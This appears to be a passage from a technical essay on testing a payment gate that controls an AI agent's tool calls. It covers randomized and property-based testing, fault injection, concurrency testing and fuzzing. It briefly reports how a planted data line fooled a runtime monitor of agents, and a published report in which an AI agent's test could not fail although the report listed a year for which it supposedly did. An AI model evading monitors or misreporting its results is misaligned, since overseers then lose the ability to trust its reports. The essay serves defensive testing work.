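A stop signal permanently ends the gate's useful activity, so all five steps have to arrive before one does. Each time, the next step and a stop signal are equally likely to come first, so the chance of completing all five steps is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Longer sequences barely help, because a long sequence almost always contains a stop signal early on.

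If any unrelated event resets progress, for example by starting a new session and clearing all approvals, the five events must be consecutive. A sequence of fifty events has only 46 places where they could start.

Matching arguments make the biggest difference. Even with only ten accounts and ten amounts, a random payment matches the approval one time in a hundred, so requiring two payments to match it reduces the odds by a factor of 10,000. If the generator makes half of all payments copy the one outstanding approval, the factor is only about 4.

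Drawing from a small pool of accounts makes F2 much easier to find, but it can't find F1 unless somebody puts the exempt account in the pool. Uniform draws have a tiny chance of finding F1 and practically no chance of finding F2. A good generator for this gate would mix several sources of account numbers, such as a small pool, recent approvals, constants from the code and the full range.

### Permissions that earlier calls use up

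Ordinary calls can cause some failures when they come in an unlucky order. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent may delete item A once and item B once. Its policy checker has an ordered list of permissions, with one deletion of B followed by one deletion of A. For each request, the checker uses the first matching permission that has not run out. The agent can delete A and then B.

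Now suppose a developer widens the first permission to cover either item. When the agent deletes A, the checker uses up the widened permission, leaving only the one that covers A. The agent then can't delete B, but it can delete A a second time, which the task forbids. The change seems only to add a permission, but it blocks a legitimate sequence and allows a forbidden one. If the agent were making payments instead, it could pay one supplier twice and another not at all.

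A test that checks each request separately, from a fresh state, cannot detect the problem, because the new policy still allows every request the old one allowed. A single successful run can also mislead, since deleting B and then A still works. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues checked six legitimate workflows, and the widened policy preserved four. They also made 67 systematic changes to policies. Five of the changed policies allowed something forbidden, 22 blocked something legitimate, and two did both.

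A random test that keeps state between requests would find the double deletion quickly if A and B were the only items. With a thousand items to choose from, two random deletions would both target A only once in a million tries. The blocked deletion is harder to catch because refusing a legitimate request breaks no safety invariant.

A better rule for choosing permissions can't always prevent the blocked deletion. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each can be used once. If the agent first deletes A, the checker must use up one of the permissions before the agent requests B or C, and either choice blocks one of those two deletions. Agenra can prove that some policy changes still allow every legitimate sequence, but a developer who relies on tests should make the generator favour repeated requests for the same few items.

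### Retries after uncertain failures

As F2 shows, the developer of a policy checker has to decide whether a call that times out uses up its permission. Agenra's checker counts the call against the usage limit and uses up the approval before the tool runs, and it restores neither if the tool fails. This is the fix that would remove F2, and it has the same drawback for legitimate retries.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues contrast this with Dyad, an open-source app builder that refunds part of a user's message quota when a message fails. That seems reasonable for chat messages, but it would be dangerous for payments if "failed" included timeouts, because the bank might already have moved the money. The payment gate correctly reduces its spending total only after a definite refusal, but it does not distinguish refusals from timeouts when handling approvals.

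A test can expose mistakes of this kind only if its simulated services sometimes fail after doing the work. A simulated bank that always confirms at once will never reveal F2. Testing against a real bank's practice system may not help much, since a well-run system rarely loses a confirmation. The tester has to cause such failures deliberately, a technique called fault injection. The gate's simulated bank already injects these faults. If its four outcomes (success, refusal, and a timeout before or after the transfer) are equally likely, it loses the confirmation of a completed transfer in a quarter of its calls.

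Injecting too many faults causes a different problem, because the test rarely reaches states that require many successful steps. Suppose a bug appears only after ten confirmed payments in a row. If confirmation is one of four equally likely outcomes, ten payments have about a one in a million chance of triggering the bug. If the bank confirmed 90% of payments, the chance would be 35%, but the test would rarely trigger a bug that needs two lost confirmations in a row. It is probably best to choose a new failure rate for each sequence, so that some sequences have almost no faults and others have mostly faults.

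### Thread timing

The payment gate has another weakness, which no test that runs one operation at a time can expose. It checks the spending total a few lines before it adds the new payment. If the control code ran two `pay` calls in separate threads, whose instructions the computer can interleave, both calls could pass the check before either updated the total. Two approved payments of $6,000 would then take spending to $12,000.

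The number of possible interleavings grows very quickly with the number of steps, and two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways. But Kulahcioglu Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, point out that many concurrency bugs depend on the order of only a few events. The bug in the gate occurs whenever each payment's check comes before the other payment's update, whatever the order of the other events.

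Choosing the next thread by a coin flip at every step rarely finds some of these bugs. If a bug appears only when one thread completes 32 steps before the other begins, the coin flips must select that thread 32 times in a row. The chance is one in 4.3 billion, the same as for F1.

In 2010, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, introduced a method that makes far fewer random choices, called probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT). They define the depth of a bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints that is enough to trigger it. The bug with the 32 steps has depth 1, and the gate's race between two payments has depth 2. To look for bugs of depth d in a program with at most n threads and k steps in total, PCT works as follows:

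1. Give each thread a different random priority, and always run the highest-priority thread that is able to run.
2. Before the run starts, pick d − 1 of the k steps at random. Whenever execution reaches one of them, move the thread that is running to a priority below all the initial ones.

Each run then finds a given bug of depth d with probability at least

1/(n × kᵈ⁻¹)

The two factors correspond to the two kinds of random choice. The thread that must be delayed at the start gets the lowest initial priority with probability 1/n. Each of the remaining d − 1 constraints holds if a priority change falls on one particular step, which has probability 1/k. PCT requires no information about which steps matter, as long as a few lucky choices are enough to trigger the bug. It finds the 32-step bug in half of its runs. If the two payments in the gate took 20 steps in total, each run would find the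 race with probability at least 1/40.

Burckhardt and colleagues tested, among other programs, a queue from which idle threads take work. The program had two threads, 1,488 steps and a known bug of depth 2, so the guaranteed minimum chance of finding the bug in one run was 1/(2 × 1,488), or about 0.0003. Over a million runs they measured a higher rate, 0.002, because the bug could arise in several ways. Inserting random delays found it with probability 0.001, and running the program repeatedly under heavy load had a measured detection rate of zero.

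This guarantee supports a stronger conclusion than the 3/n bound does. If the queue contained a bug of depth 2, about 8,900 runs would have a 95% chance of finding it. So 8,900 clean runs are good evidence that no such bug exists for that input, whereas ordinary random testing can only put a bound on the failure rate. The guarantee weakens quickly for deeper bugs. At depth 3, the guaranteed chance per run for the same queue falls to one in 4.4 million. Nobody knows the depth of an undiscovered bug, and ordinary conditional code can increase it.

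The worst-case guarantee is also a poor guide to which method finds the most bugs. In *REINS*, Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026) ran several methods on programs with 1,500 planted concurrency bugs, for five hours per program. PCT found 413 bugs when set to depth 3 and 489 when set to depth 10. A random walk, which picks a thread at random at every step, found 439, so picking threads this way was less of a handicap here than the theory suggests. Both methods found few new bugs after about an hour. SURW, a newer method designed to sample the possible interleavings more uniformly, found 731. REINS, in which an AI agent reads the code and proposes suspicious orderings, found 769. Each method was run only once, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

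No method found more than about 51% of the bugs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to giving each program one fixed input, since some bugs need different data. According to *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025), methods that control thread timing generally explore the interleavings of a fixed input without also searching for inputs. Burckhardt and colleagues likewise assume that somebody has already supplied suitable inputs. For the gate, even a perfect scheduler would find nothing if the two payments came to less than $10,000. When a bug needs both a rare input and a rare interleaving, the chance of triggering it is the product of the two probabilities.

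### Making rare sequences more likely

**Weighted operations** are the easiest repair. In the example with twelve kinds of event, a tester could leave the stop signal out of half the sequences. This raises the average chance of triggering F2 from 3% to about 25%, and the other half still test the stop rule. The change matters even more for the gate's original test. If `approve`, `pay` and `stop` are equally likely, an average of two operations come before the first stop signal, and fewer than 2% of sequences get through ten operations without one.

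But weights that favour one bug can hide another. Burckhardt and colleagues note that biasing a coin flip towards running one thread first creates an equal bias against bugs that appear when the other runs first, so it makes sense to vary the weights between sequences. Changing the weights also takes the generator further from the operational profile, so the simple 3/n bound no longer holds for real use.

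**Restored deep states** let a test start in or near a rare situation instead of having to reach it by chance. A test of the gate could begin with $9,500 already spent and one approval outstanding, so that the next few operations are likely to reach the spending limit. *StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tried this with AI agents that test software by operating its screen, using 61 tasks that normally require a long series of actions. Agents that started from the initial screen completed none of the tasks, but they completed 10.4% when a second agent had written a checkpoint, a file that restores the program to the required state. GPT-6 Astra, tested separately, went from 0% to 14.2%. These agents are not random generators, but they also have difficulty getting through the many steps needed before the test itself can begin.

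The main obstacle was producing a correct state. Even with a checkpoint, only 36.6% of trials began in a valid starting state. A restored program could also pass every check of its internal data and still display the wrong thing on the screen. Similarly, if a test of the payment gate restored the $9,500 total but not the earlier transfers in the trace, the property would add up only the new transfers and could miss a breach of the limit. A tester could also restore a state that the gate can never reach, and then waste time on a violation that can't happen. States saved from real runs avoid this problem, at least until somebody changes the code.

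In **deterministic simulation**, the test controls everything unpredictable. The control code runs with a simulated clock, a simulated network and a scheduler that picks which thread runs next, all driven by one random seed. A developer can repeat a failed run exactly by reusing its seed. *Fray* (2025) describes a tool that does this for thread timing in programs on the Java virtual machine, and it can run a chosen interleaving or replay one that failed.

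Simulation also saves time. If each of 10,000 sequences contained one real 30-second timeout, the waiting alone would take more than three days. A simulated clock can skip the waiting, so the same sequences might take seconds. The tester can then run far more sequences, although F2 is no more likely in any one of them.

Replay works only if the simulation controls every source of randomness. A single call to the real clock or to a live language model can make the same seed produce a different run. The simulated services also behave only in ways their developers thought of. If the real bank sometimes carries out a transfer an hour after reporting a timeout and the simulated bank never does, no seed will produce that sequence.

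## Violations that the tested property does not express

A test detects a violation only if the property returns false when the violation occurs. If a run triggers a violation with probability q, and the property returns false on a violating run with probability d, each run exposes the fault with probability q × d. Running more tests compensates when either factor is small but not zero. If the property returns true on every violating run, d is zero and no number of tests will expose the fault.

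*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that drops half the elements passes this test, and so does one that always returns an empty list. Maaz and colleagues use the same incomplete property to introduce property-based testing, so the mistake is easy to make.

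A d of zero has four common causes, each needing a different remedy: the property may be too weak, the trace may lack the relevant event, the rule may compare two runs, or the dangerous path may lie outside the tested component.

### Properties that are too weak

The gate's approval invariant requires every transfer of $1,000 or more to have its own earlier approval. A developer in a hurry might write this instead:

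```
for each transfer of $1,000 or more in the trace:
    an approval for the same account and amount came earlier
```

This property would catch F1 if the generator ever paid the exempt account without an approval. It can never catch F2, because when the gate pays $1,000 twice under one approval, both transfers have a matching earlier approval and the property returns true. A property that counts transfers and approvals returns false at the second transfer.

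*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar gaps in tests of real Python libraries. In the plotting library seaborn, the method `Plot.on` should return a modified copy of a plot and leave the original unchanged. A faulty version returns the copy but also changes the original, and a check that the result is a new object still passes. A test of the gate would have the same gap if it checked that `pay` returned "denied" but not that no money moved.

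Weak properties are probably common. *Solady* is a library of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) reports that the human-written properties in Solady's tests caught an average of only 31.7% of deliberately planted faults. Planting faults, known as mutation testing, can reveal weak properties, although some of the misses may be due to the input generators rather than the properties.

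### Events missing from the trace

Even the counting property can miss F2 if the trace is incomplete. Suppose the test adds a transfer to the trace only when `pay` returns "done". In F2 the confirmation gets lost, so the first transfer never enters the trace. After a successful retry, the trace contains one approval and one transfer, and the property passes. The test can avoid this by having the simulated bank record each transfer when the money moves, whatever `pay` returns.

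If approvals are missing from the log, the property fails on legitimate payments. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found this problem in three collections of recorded agent runs used to study attacks. They replayed the runs through MonPoly, a program that checks sequences of events against rules about the past, such as "a payment requires an earlier approval". Explicit approvals were missing from all 6,899 runs in the AgentDojo collection and from nearly all the runs in the other two. None of the collections recorded real times, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with deadlines.

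Without approvals, the rules flagged every risky type of action and did only as well as a keyword filter would have. Five of the rules together flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

Adding an approval field to AgentDojo's records would not have helped, because the user sends one message at the start and cannot respond to a proposed action. τ-bench is a set of customer-service tasks whose rules require the agent to ask for confirmation, and in 52.5% of 1,980 runs the user gave permission before the agent made a change. A test of an approval rule therefore needs a simulated person who can approve actions, like the one in the gate's test.

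Richer traces made more precise rules possible. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule that flagged every unapproved transfer caught 79% of successful attacks and flagged 44% of harmless runs. When Kekatos and colleagues limited the rule to payees that had not appeared in earlier account data, the figures fell to 70% and 24%. But an attacker could write to that data, and one planted line formatted like an account record made the new rule accept 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. Accepting payees only from the results of lookups the agent had actually made stopped this attack without reducing detection. Both versions of the rule gave identical results on traces without planted lines, so a test without an attacker could not have distinguished them.

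The researchers recommend recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the approval used, and the state before and after. For the gate's stop rule, the trace also has to record when each tool started, because a log of completed calls doesn't show whether a call began before or after the stop signal.

Sometimes a program's output doesn't show the behavior that a test is meant to check. Naziri and colleagues give an example from cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs. Its manual explains which lines of a configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but its output doesn't show how it read a given line. An AI agent worked around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. The agent's test wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question, and an error meant that cronie had read that line as another setting. Developers who control the code can add a log entry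 instead.

### Rules that compare two runs

Suppose the company adds a rule that the model must not learn the company's bank balance. A single trace may not show whether the gate follows this rule. If the reply to a payment includes the words "low funds", the gate might be revealing something about the balance, or it might attach those words to every reply. A tester has to run the gate again with a different balance to find out.

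This kind of rule is called noninterference, and *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' tool calls, traces it to work by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982. For a deterministic program, it requires that for every ordinary input x and every pair of secrets s and s′,

view(x, s) = view(x, s′)

where the view is everything an observer can see. Noninterference is not a safety invariant, because it does not say which individual traces are acceptable. But two finite traces are enough to show a violation, so random testing still works if each test runs the gate twice:

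```
repeat 10,000 times:
    steps = random list of operations
    seed = random number          # fixes the bank's timeouts and refusals
    a, b = two random balances from $20,000 to $100,000
    view_a = run(steps, seed, balance = a)    # all that the model receives
    view_b = run(steps, seed, balance = b)
    if view_a != view_b:
        return shrink(steps, seed, a, b)
report "no difference found"
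```

Both runs use the same seed, because otherwise a timeout in only one of them would look like a leak. Both balances are well above the gate's $10,000 limit, so neither run can fail for lack of money. Such a failure would reveal something about the balance, but the company presumably accepts that. *AgentSecBench* (2026) makes this kind of exception explicit by defining noninterference "with permitted leakage" for agents.

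Suppose the gate adds "low funds" to its replies whenever the day's opening balance is below $50,000. A one-run test that searched the replies for the balance itself would never find this leak. In the two-run test, about 47% of the random pairs have one balance on each side of $50,000, so a few sequences with payments should be enough to find it. Comparing everything the model receives also catches balances that the gate has encoded or paraphrased.

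Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014), in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, used QuickCheck to test a secrecy rule called noninterference on designs for simple computers that track secret data. Their best methods quickly found counterexamples for more than 45 bugs. They concluded that efficient testing depended on both how they formulated the property and how they generated the programs.

The comparison is harder when the test includes a language model, because the model's output can vary even if the secret stays the same. *PACE* therefore allows a small difference between the two distributions of outputs, and estimating that difference takes many runs. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an experiment that changes only a person's income and checks whether the agent's output changes, even if the output never repeats the figure. A control run lets the agent use the income, to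 confirm that the income can affect the output. The gate's test needs a control too, because every pair would match if a mistake in the test left both views empty.

Two-run tests are also useful when nobody knows the correct output. In Naziri and colleagues' study, 21% of the tests an AI agent wrote mainly compared two runs. One of these checked that a language model server gave the same response to a request regardless of what other requests it was handling.

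### Paths outside the tested component

F3 bypasses the gate, so a trace of the gate's decisions does not include the payment, and every property about `pay` correctly returns true.

To expose the fault, the generator must be extended to include `schedule_payment`, the simulated bank must carry out scheduled transfers and record them in the trace, and the test must move the simulated clock past the due date. If the test stopped right after scheduling a payment, no money would have moved and every invariant would still hold. With these changes, very short sequences are enough.

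| Invariant | A sequence that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Spending | Schedule $10,001 for tomorrow, advance the clock by a day |
| Approval | Schedule $1,000 for tomorrow, advance the clock by a day |
| Stop | Schedule $1 for tomorrow, send the stop signal, advance the clock by a day |

Automated tools can easily miss F3 because they usually work on the component the user names. Anthropic's testing agent, for example, has instructions not to look elsewhere if it finds no properties in the function or file it is analyzing. In SpecGuardBench, every test scenario is a single call to one chosen function. A tool pointed at `pay` would be unlikely to call `schedule_payment`.

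It is safer to write the invariants about the bank account and let the generator choose from the control code's own list of tools. The test then includes new tools automatically. It could still miss a shell command that contacts the bank directly, since random text would almost never form a valid bank request. Keeping the bank credentials in the gate alone would block both that route and F3, and a tester can check that the bank rejects requests without credentials.

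### Deciding what counts as a failure

The gate has three clear rules, but much of the software around a model has no such rules. Without them, testers face the oracle problem, which is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect. In *LogicHunter*, Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied this problem in LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three popular libraries for building agents. An error message from one of these libraries may result from a bug in the library or from a test that used it incorrectly, and many bugs produce no error.

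LogicHunter uses a language model to write tests that include small checks of expected behavior. One test inserted the same fact into a LlamaIndex database twice and checked that the database held only one copy. It held two, because the code compared a list with a tuple, which Python never treats as equal. LogicHunter found 40 new bugs, of which 32 were silent, and developers confirmed 30.

However, two developers examined 1,000 distinct failures and judged only 28 to be real bugs. Long and colleagues therefore had an AI agent investigate each failure by reading the documentation and source code and running experiments. It reported a bug only if four independent sessions agreed. About 91% of its reports were correct, and it recognized 72% of the real bugs. A person would have to review 1.1 reports per real bug, compared with about 36 unfiltered failures.

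This is a large saving, but it only helps with false alarms. LogicHunter discards passing tests before the agent sees them, so the agent never reviews a violation that satisfies a weak expectation.

### Properties written by language models

Many developers find properties hard to write, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. In an early study, Vikram and colleagues (2023) found that only 41% of the generated tests ran and passed, and that the tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026) notes a related weakness in unit tests written by language models, as these tests often take little account of the program's structure.

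Anthropic's agent, described in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), did better by running and revising its tests. It produced 984 bug reports on 100 Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that a model had ranked highest, and judged 56% valid and 32% worth reporting. Of the 21 reports with a top score in a later ranking, 18 were valid.

The agent also has to check that passing tests are meaningful. In one run, it noticed that a test had passed only because the code around it suppressed all errors. When it removed the suppression, the test failed and revealed a bug. But this self-check is not fully reliable. One published report, about a function that calculates the date of Easter, contains a test that ignores all exceptions, including failed assertions. As printed, the test cannot fail, although the report lists a year for which it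 supposedly did.

The same report shows that a property can sound obvious and still be wrong. The agent assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but the maintainers replied that the function intentionally returned non-Sunday dates because of a difference between calendars.

Naziri and colleagues tested newer models on ten programs, including compilers and databases. With the Anthropic agent now running on Claude Opus 5, nine of 30 sampled test failures were real bugs, compared with four of 30 for a simpler tool that doesn't run its own tests. After further filtering, the researchers reported 180 bugs found with the agent. Maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected three so far. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The others were wrong results that a test without a suitable property would have missed.

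These studies count the bugs that models find but provide little information about the violations that model-written checks miss. SpecGuardBench measures both missed violations and wrongly rejected valid code. Each of its 291 tasks gives an agent a short written requirement and a working implementation from one of 13 Python projects. The agent writes checks and a set of scenarios to run them on. Zhong and colleagues then apply the checks to the correct implementation, to a version that violates the requirement, and to at least one alternative that still satisfies it. The checks count as faithful if they reject only the violating version. All the violating versions had passed the project's existing tests.

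| Model | Violation detected | Valid code rejected | Faithful checks | Share of missed violations that remained when the scenario was known to expose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82% | 23% | 62% | About a third |
| GLM-5.3 | 74% | 15% | 63% | About half |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% | 21% | 50% | About three quarters |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 27% | 45% | About three quarters |

False alarms, in which a check demanded something that the requirement did not, made up 42% to 60% of each agent's failures. The last column covers the other mistake, missed violations. For this test, the researchers replaced the agents' scenarios with ones known to expose the violation and left the checks unchanged. Claude Opus 5 had missed 35% of the violations, and its checks still missed about three quarters of those, so generating more inputs would probably not have helped in roughly a quarter of the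 tasks.

### Errors of intent

Supporters of property-based testing can reply that writing even imperfect properties is valuable, because it forces developers to decide what they want and exposes mistaken ideas early. This matches the experience of Hriţcu and colleagues, who tested their designs before trying to prove them correct. Testing exposed broken definitions and helped them discover the invariants that the proof needed. Similarly, writing "no two transfers share an approval" raises the question of what happens after a timeout, and answering it would probably prevent F2.

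The benefit is smaller if the property comes from the code. Zhong and colleagues repeated 100 of their tasks but showed the agents the faulty implementation, with instructions to follow the written requirement. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 detected half as many violations as before, and when its checks rejected the faulty code, it usually concluded that the checks were wrong. A model that wrote properties from the gate's code might likewise assume the exemption for account 3141592653 is intentional and include it in the approval rule. F1 would then satisfy the property, so neither testing nor a formal proof would reveal the mistake.

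Writing properties from the requirements, ideally before the code exists, therefore seems better. In Naziri and colleagues' study, 78% of the agent's properties came from documentation, which may help explain why the agent found so many real bugs. But even a developer who thinks carefully about what `pay` should do may never think of F3, because finding it requires asking what else can move the company's money.

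## Coverage-guided fuzzing and adversarial search

The random tests described so far draw each input independently, so a test that comes close to a violation has no effect on the next one. Coverage-guided fuzzing and adversarial search use the results of earlier tests to choose later inputs. This cuts the number of tests needed to find some faults by a factor of a million, but not others. Either way, the 3/n bound no longer applies when the tests find no violations, because the inputs aren't independent draws from one distribution.

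### The fuzzing loop

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few inputs, makes small changes to them, and keeps any changed input that makes the program do something new. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, set out the general algorithm. With an invariant check in place of the usual crash check, it looks like this:

```
saved = a few starting inputs
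repeat until time runs out:
    seed = choose an input from saved
    n = decide how many mutations to spend on seed
    repeat n times:
        input = mutate(seed)
        run the program on input and record the branches it takes
        if the trace breaks an invariant:
            report input
        else if the run took a new branch:
            add input to saved
```

The fuzzer records branches by adding a few instructions wherever the program's path can split. AFL, the popular fuzzer that Böhme and colleagues set out to improve, also counts roughly how often a run takes each branch. It treats an input as new if the run takes a branch twice instead of once, but not if the run takes it 102 times instead of 101. AFL mutates inputs crudely, by flipping bits, adding small numbers, substituting boundary values, and inserting or deleting blocks of bytes.

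Such mutations would make most stored sequences of payments and approvals invalid. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) describes the standard remedy, which combines fuzzing with the generators used in property-based testing. The generator takes its random choices from a string of bytes that the fuzzer mutates, and it turns any such string into a valid sequence of operations. But changing an early byte can change how the generator interprets all the later ones. If a mutation changes the kind of the first operation, the rest of the sequence may change completely, and the fuzzer loses the progress the old sequence had made.

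### Finding the exempt account

Suppose the payment gate compared account numbers one byte at a time. F1's exempt account, 3141592653, consists of the bytes 187, 64, 230 and 77. The fuzzer starts with an unapproved $1,000 payment to another account, which the gate denies. Each mutation replaces one randomly chosen byte of the payment's four-byte account number with a random value.

A mutation picks the first byte with probability 1/4 and sets it to 187 with probability 1/256, so it gets the first byte right about once in 1,024 tries. The comparison then moves on to the second byte. That is a new branch, so the fuzzer saves the input. If it always mutates the input that has got furthest, it needs on average

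4 × (4 × 256) = 4,096

tries to match all four bytes. Uniform random draws need 256⁴, or 4.3 billion. After the fourth match the gate makes the payment without an approval, and the property returns false.

Real fuzzers are less efficient because they also spend time on other inputs and other bytes.

| How the tester searches for the exempt account | Average or typical number of tries | Time at 1 millisecond per test |
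|---|---|---|
| Uniform random account numbers | 4.3 billion | 50 days |
| Feedback after each byte, always mutating the furthest input | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| The same, but the account number is 4 bytes of a 100-byte input | 102,400 | 1.7 minutes |
| Feedback after each byte, 65,536 mutations of every saved input | 262,144 | 4.4 minutes |

The last row comes from Böhme and colleagues, who use the same arithmetic for a program that crashes on one four-letter word. They found that AFL runs too many inputs that follow paths it has already tested often. Their modified version, AFLFast, tries only a few mutations of each seed at first, doubles the number each time it returns to that seed, and favours seeds that reach rarely used paths. In 24-hour runs, AFLFast found six vulnerabilities about seven times as fast as AFL, plus three that AFL did not find.

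The actual gate compares the whole account number at once. An account that matches in three bytes out of four takes the same branch as one that matches in none, so the fuzzer discards it. A fuzzer that only ever changed one byte of a saved input would do worse than random draws here, because it could reach the exempt account only from a saved input that already had three bytes right.

The compiler can split the comparison into four one-byte comparisons, which restores the feedback. Some fuzzers instead record how close the two compared values are. Neither method helps if the gate looks up exempt accounts in a table by a hash (a scrambled version of the number), because a nearly correct number is then no closer to a match than any other.

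The other solution is to calculate the input using symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns, collects the conditions along a path through the program, and uses a constraint solver to find values that satisfy them. The solver can immediately find values for F1, where the conditions are that nobody has sent a stop signal, the amount is at least $1,000 and within the limit, and the account equals 3141592653.

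But symbolic execution is slow per test, and it requires a model of everything the program interacts with. Böhme and colleagues compared AFLFast with KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, giving each an hour on the programs from the original KLEE study. KLEE found six of the nine known errors faster, but AFLFast found five new bugs that KLEE missed. They attribute these misses partly to gaps in KLEE's model of the environment. For the payment gate, a similar gap might be a bank model in which every transfer either succeeds or fails, with no lost confirmations. It makes sense to combine the two techniques, for example by running a fuzzer and calling the solver only when the fuzzer gets stuck at a branch.

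### Why branch feedback misses the reused approval

F2, the approval that remains valid after a timeout, is not behind a hard-to-reach branch. A small payment, an approved large payment, one denial of each kind, a refusal and a timeout together run every line of `pay`. They also take every branch in both directions, except the check for the exempt account.

Each event that leads to the fault is ordinary on its own. Suppose a $5 payment has timed out in one test and an approved $1,000 payment has gone through in another. A third test, in which an approved $1,000 payment times out, then takes no new branch. AFL records branches individually, not in combination, so it would discard this test, even though simply repeating the payment would break the invariant.

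The gate's random test still finds F2 easily, but branch feedback doesn't help find it. A tester can fix this by having the fuzzer treat a summary of the gate's state as if it were a branch. Suppose the summary counts approvals granted, approvals still unused, and large transfers made. A normal approved payment gives 1, 0, 1. A payment that loses its confirmation gives 1, 1, 1, which is new, so the fuzzer saves the sequence and mutates it. The summary has to be chosen with some care, because if it included the exact amount spent, the fuzzer would treat almost every input as new and save it.

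### Climbing a numeric score

Targeted property-based testing scores each input by how close it came to a violation, instead of checking whether it did something new. The search makes a small change to the best-scoring input and keeps the change if the score improves. Many versions occasionally accept a worse score so that the search can move on from an input that no small change improves.

Suppose a tester is checking the faulty gate that compares past spending with the limit without adding the new payment. The tester allows only payments below $1,000, so none needs an approval. The average payment is about $500, so a typical sequence would need around twenty payments to reach $10,000. If `approve`, `pay` and `stop` are equally likely, fewer than one random sequence in a million contains twenty payments before the first stop signal.

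A targeted search that uses total spending as its score has a much easier task. Removing an early stop signal, adding a payment or increasing an amount can each raise the total, and the search keeps every change that does. It should reach the limit within a few thousand tries at most, and can then test the gate where a mistake in the limit check would matter.

The score has to rise before the violation occurs. Total spending is useless for F2 because the gate keeps the total accurate. Transfers minus approvals is only slightly better, since it is zero both before anything has happened and after a legitimate approved payment. The number of completed transfers whose approvals are still unused would work, but a developer who thought of it would probably have noticed the bug already. Targeted testing seems most useful for limits on quantities, such as money, time or memory, where getting closer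 to the limit has an obvious meaning.

### Generators written by AI agents

Coverage feedback may be unnecessary if the generator is good enough. Vikram tested this with Gentoo, a system in which an AI coding agent reads a library's source code, writes a generator for it, runs short fuzzing sessions and improves the generator. Each agent had up to an hour, and generators cost an average of $7.54 to $12.84 each, depending on the version of Gentoo. The experiment covered seven Java libraries, including a JavaScript interpreter and a file compressor. Each generator ran for three hours with coverage guidance and three hours without.

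At least one version of Gentoo reached significantly more branches than the human-written generator on four of the seven libraries. Coverage guidance increased the number of branches reached by the human-written generators by 40% on average, but made no significant difference to the agents' generators on any library. For the compressor, the human-written generator produced random bytes, so the fuzzer had to find the file format by trial and error, and guidance added 229%. The agent had written the format into its generator, so the fuzzer had little left to find.

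On BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java programs, the agents reached 54% fewer branches than the human-written generator. That generator used BCEL's own functions to build valid programs. The agents instead tried to write the files byte by byte, and the library rejected many of these files early on. In another case, an agent simplified its inputs so that a larger share would compile, and reached less code as a result.

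Gentoo's results measure branches reached rather than violations found, and the two can diverge. Kim describes a new generator for testing an authorization system. It improved coverage by only 4% over a hand-coded generator but detected 28% more problems before release. The team using it also had about 80 hand-written property checks, without which the better inputs would have been much less useful.

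### The rising cost of new bugs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how far adding computers can compensate for a weak search, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They simulated the use of thousands of machines by dividing the recorded discovery times by two, four, eight and so on, as if the fuzzer had produced inputs that many times as fast. This method is optimistic because it ignores the overhead of sharing saved inputs between machines.

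With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. In one set of programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would have cut the time from 5 hours and 40 minutes to less than a minute. But to find more bugs in the same time, the number of machines had to be multiplied by a roughly constant factor for each further bug, so it grew exponentially.

The reason is that some bugs are enormously rarer than others. If input draws trigger bug i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of bugs found after n independent draws is

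the sum over all bugs of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

A bug contributes almost nothing to this sum until n approaches 1/pᵢ, and almost one soon afterwards. If a program has bugs that affect one input in 1,000, one in 2,000, one in 4,000 and so on, each doubling of n adds about one to the sum. The pattern is an empirical regularity, not a theorem, and it fails if all bugs are equally likely or only one is left. In those cases, doubling the number of machines nearly doubles the chance of finding a given bug, as long as that chance is small.

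This is somewhat reassuring for a defender who has already fuzzed a program heavily, because an attacker with the same fuzzer would need far more machines to find much that is new, though an attacker with a better fuzzer would not. Comparing F1's account number byte by byte cuts the work from 4.3 billion tries to 4,096, a factor of about a million, which is equivalent to doubling the hardware twenty times. Several practitioners who responded to Böhme and Falk's results also concluded that improving the fuzzer helps more than scaling it up.

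### The average input and the worst input

A fuzzer spreads its effort over the program, while an adversarial search concentrates on causing a violation. Let f(x) be the chance that input x leads to a violation. For deterministic control code, f(x) is either 0 or 1. Random testing estimates the average

p = the sum over all inputs of P(x) × f(x)

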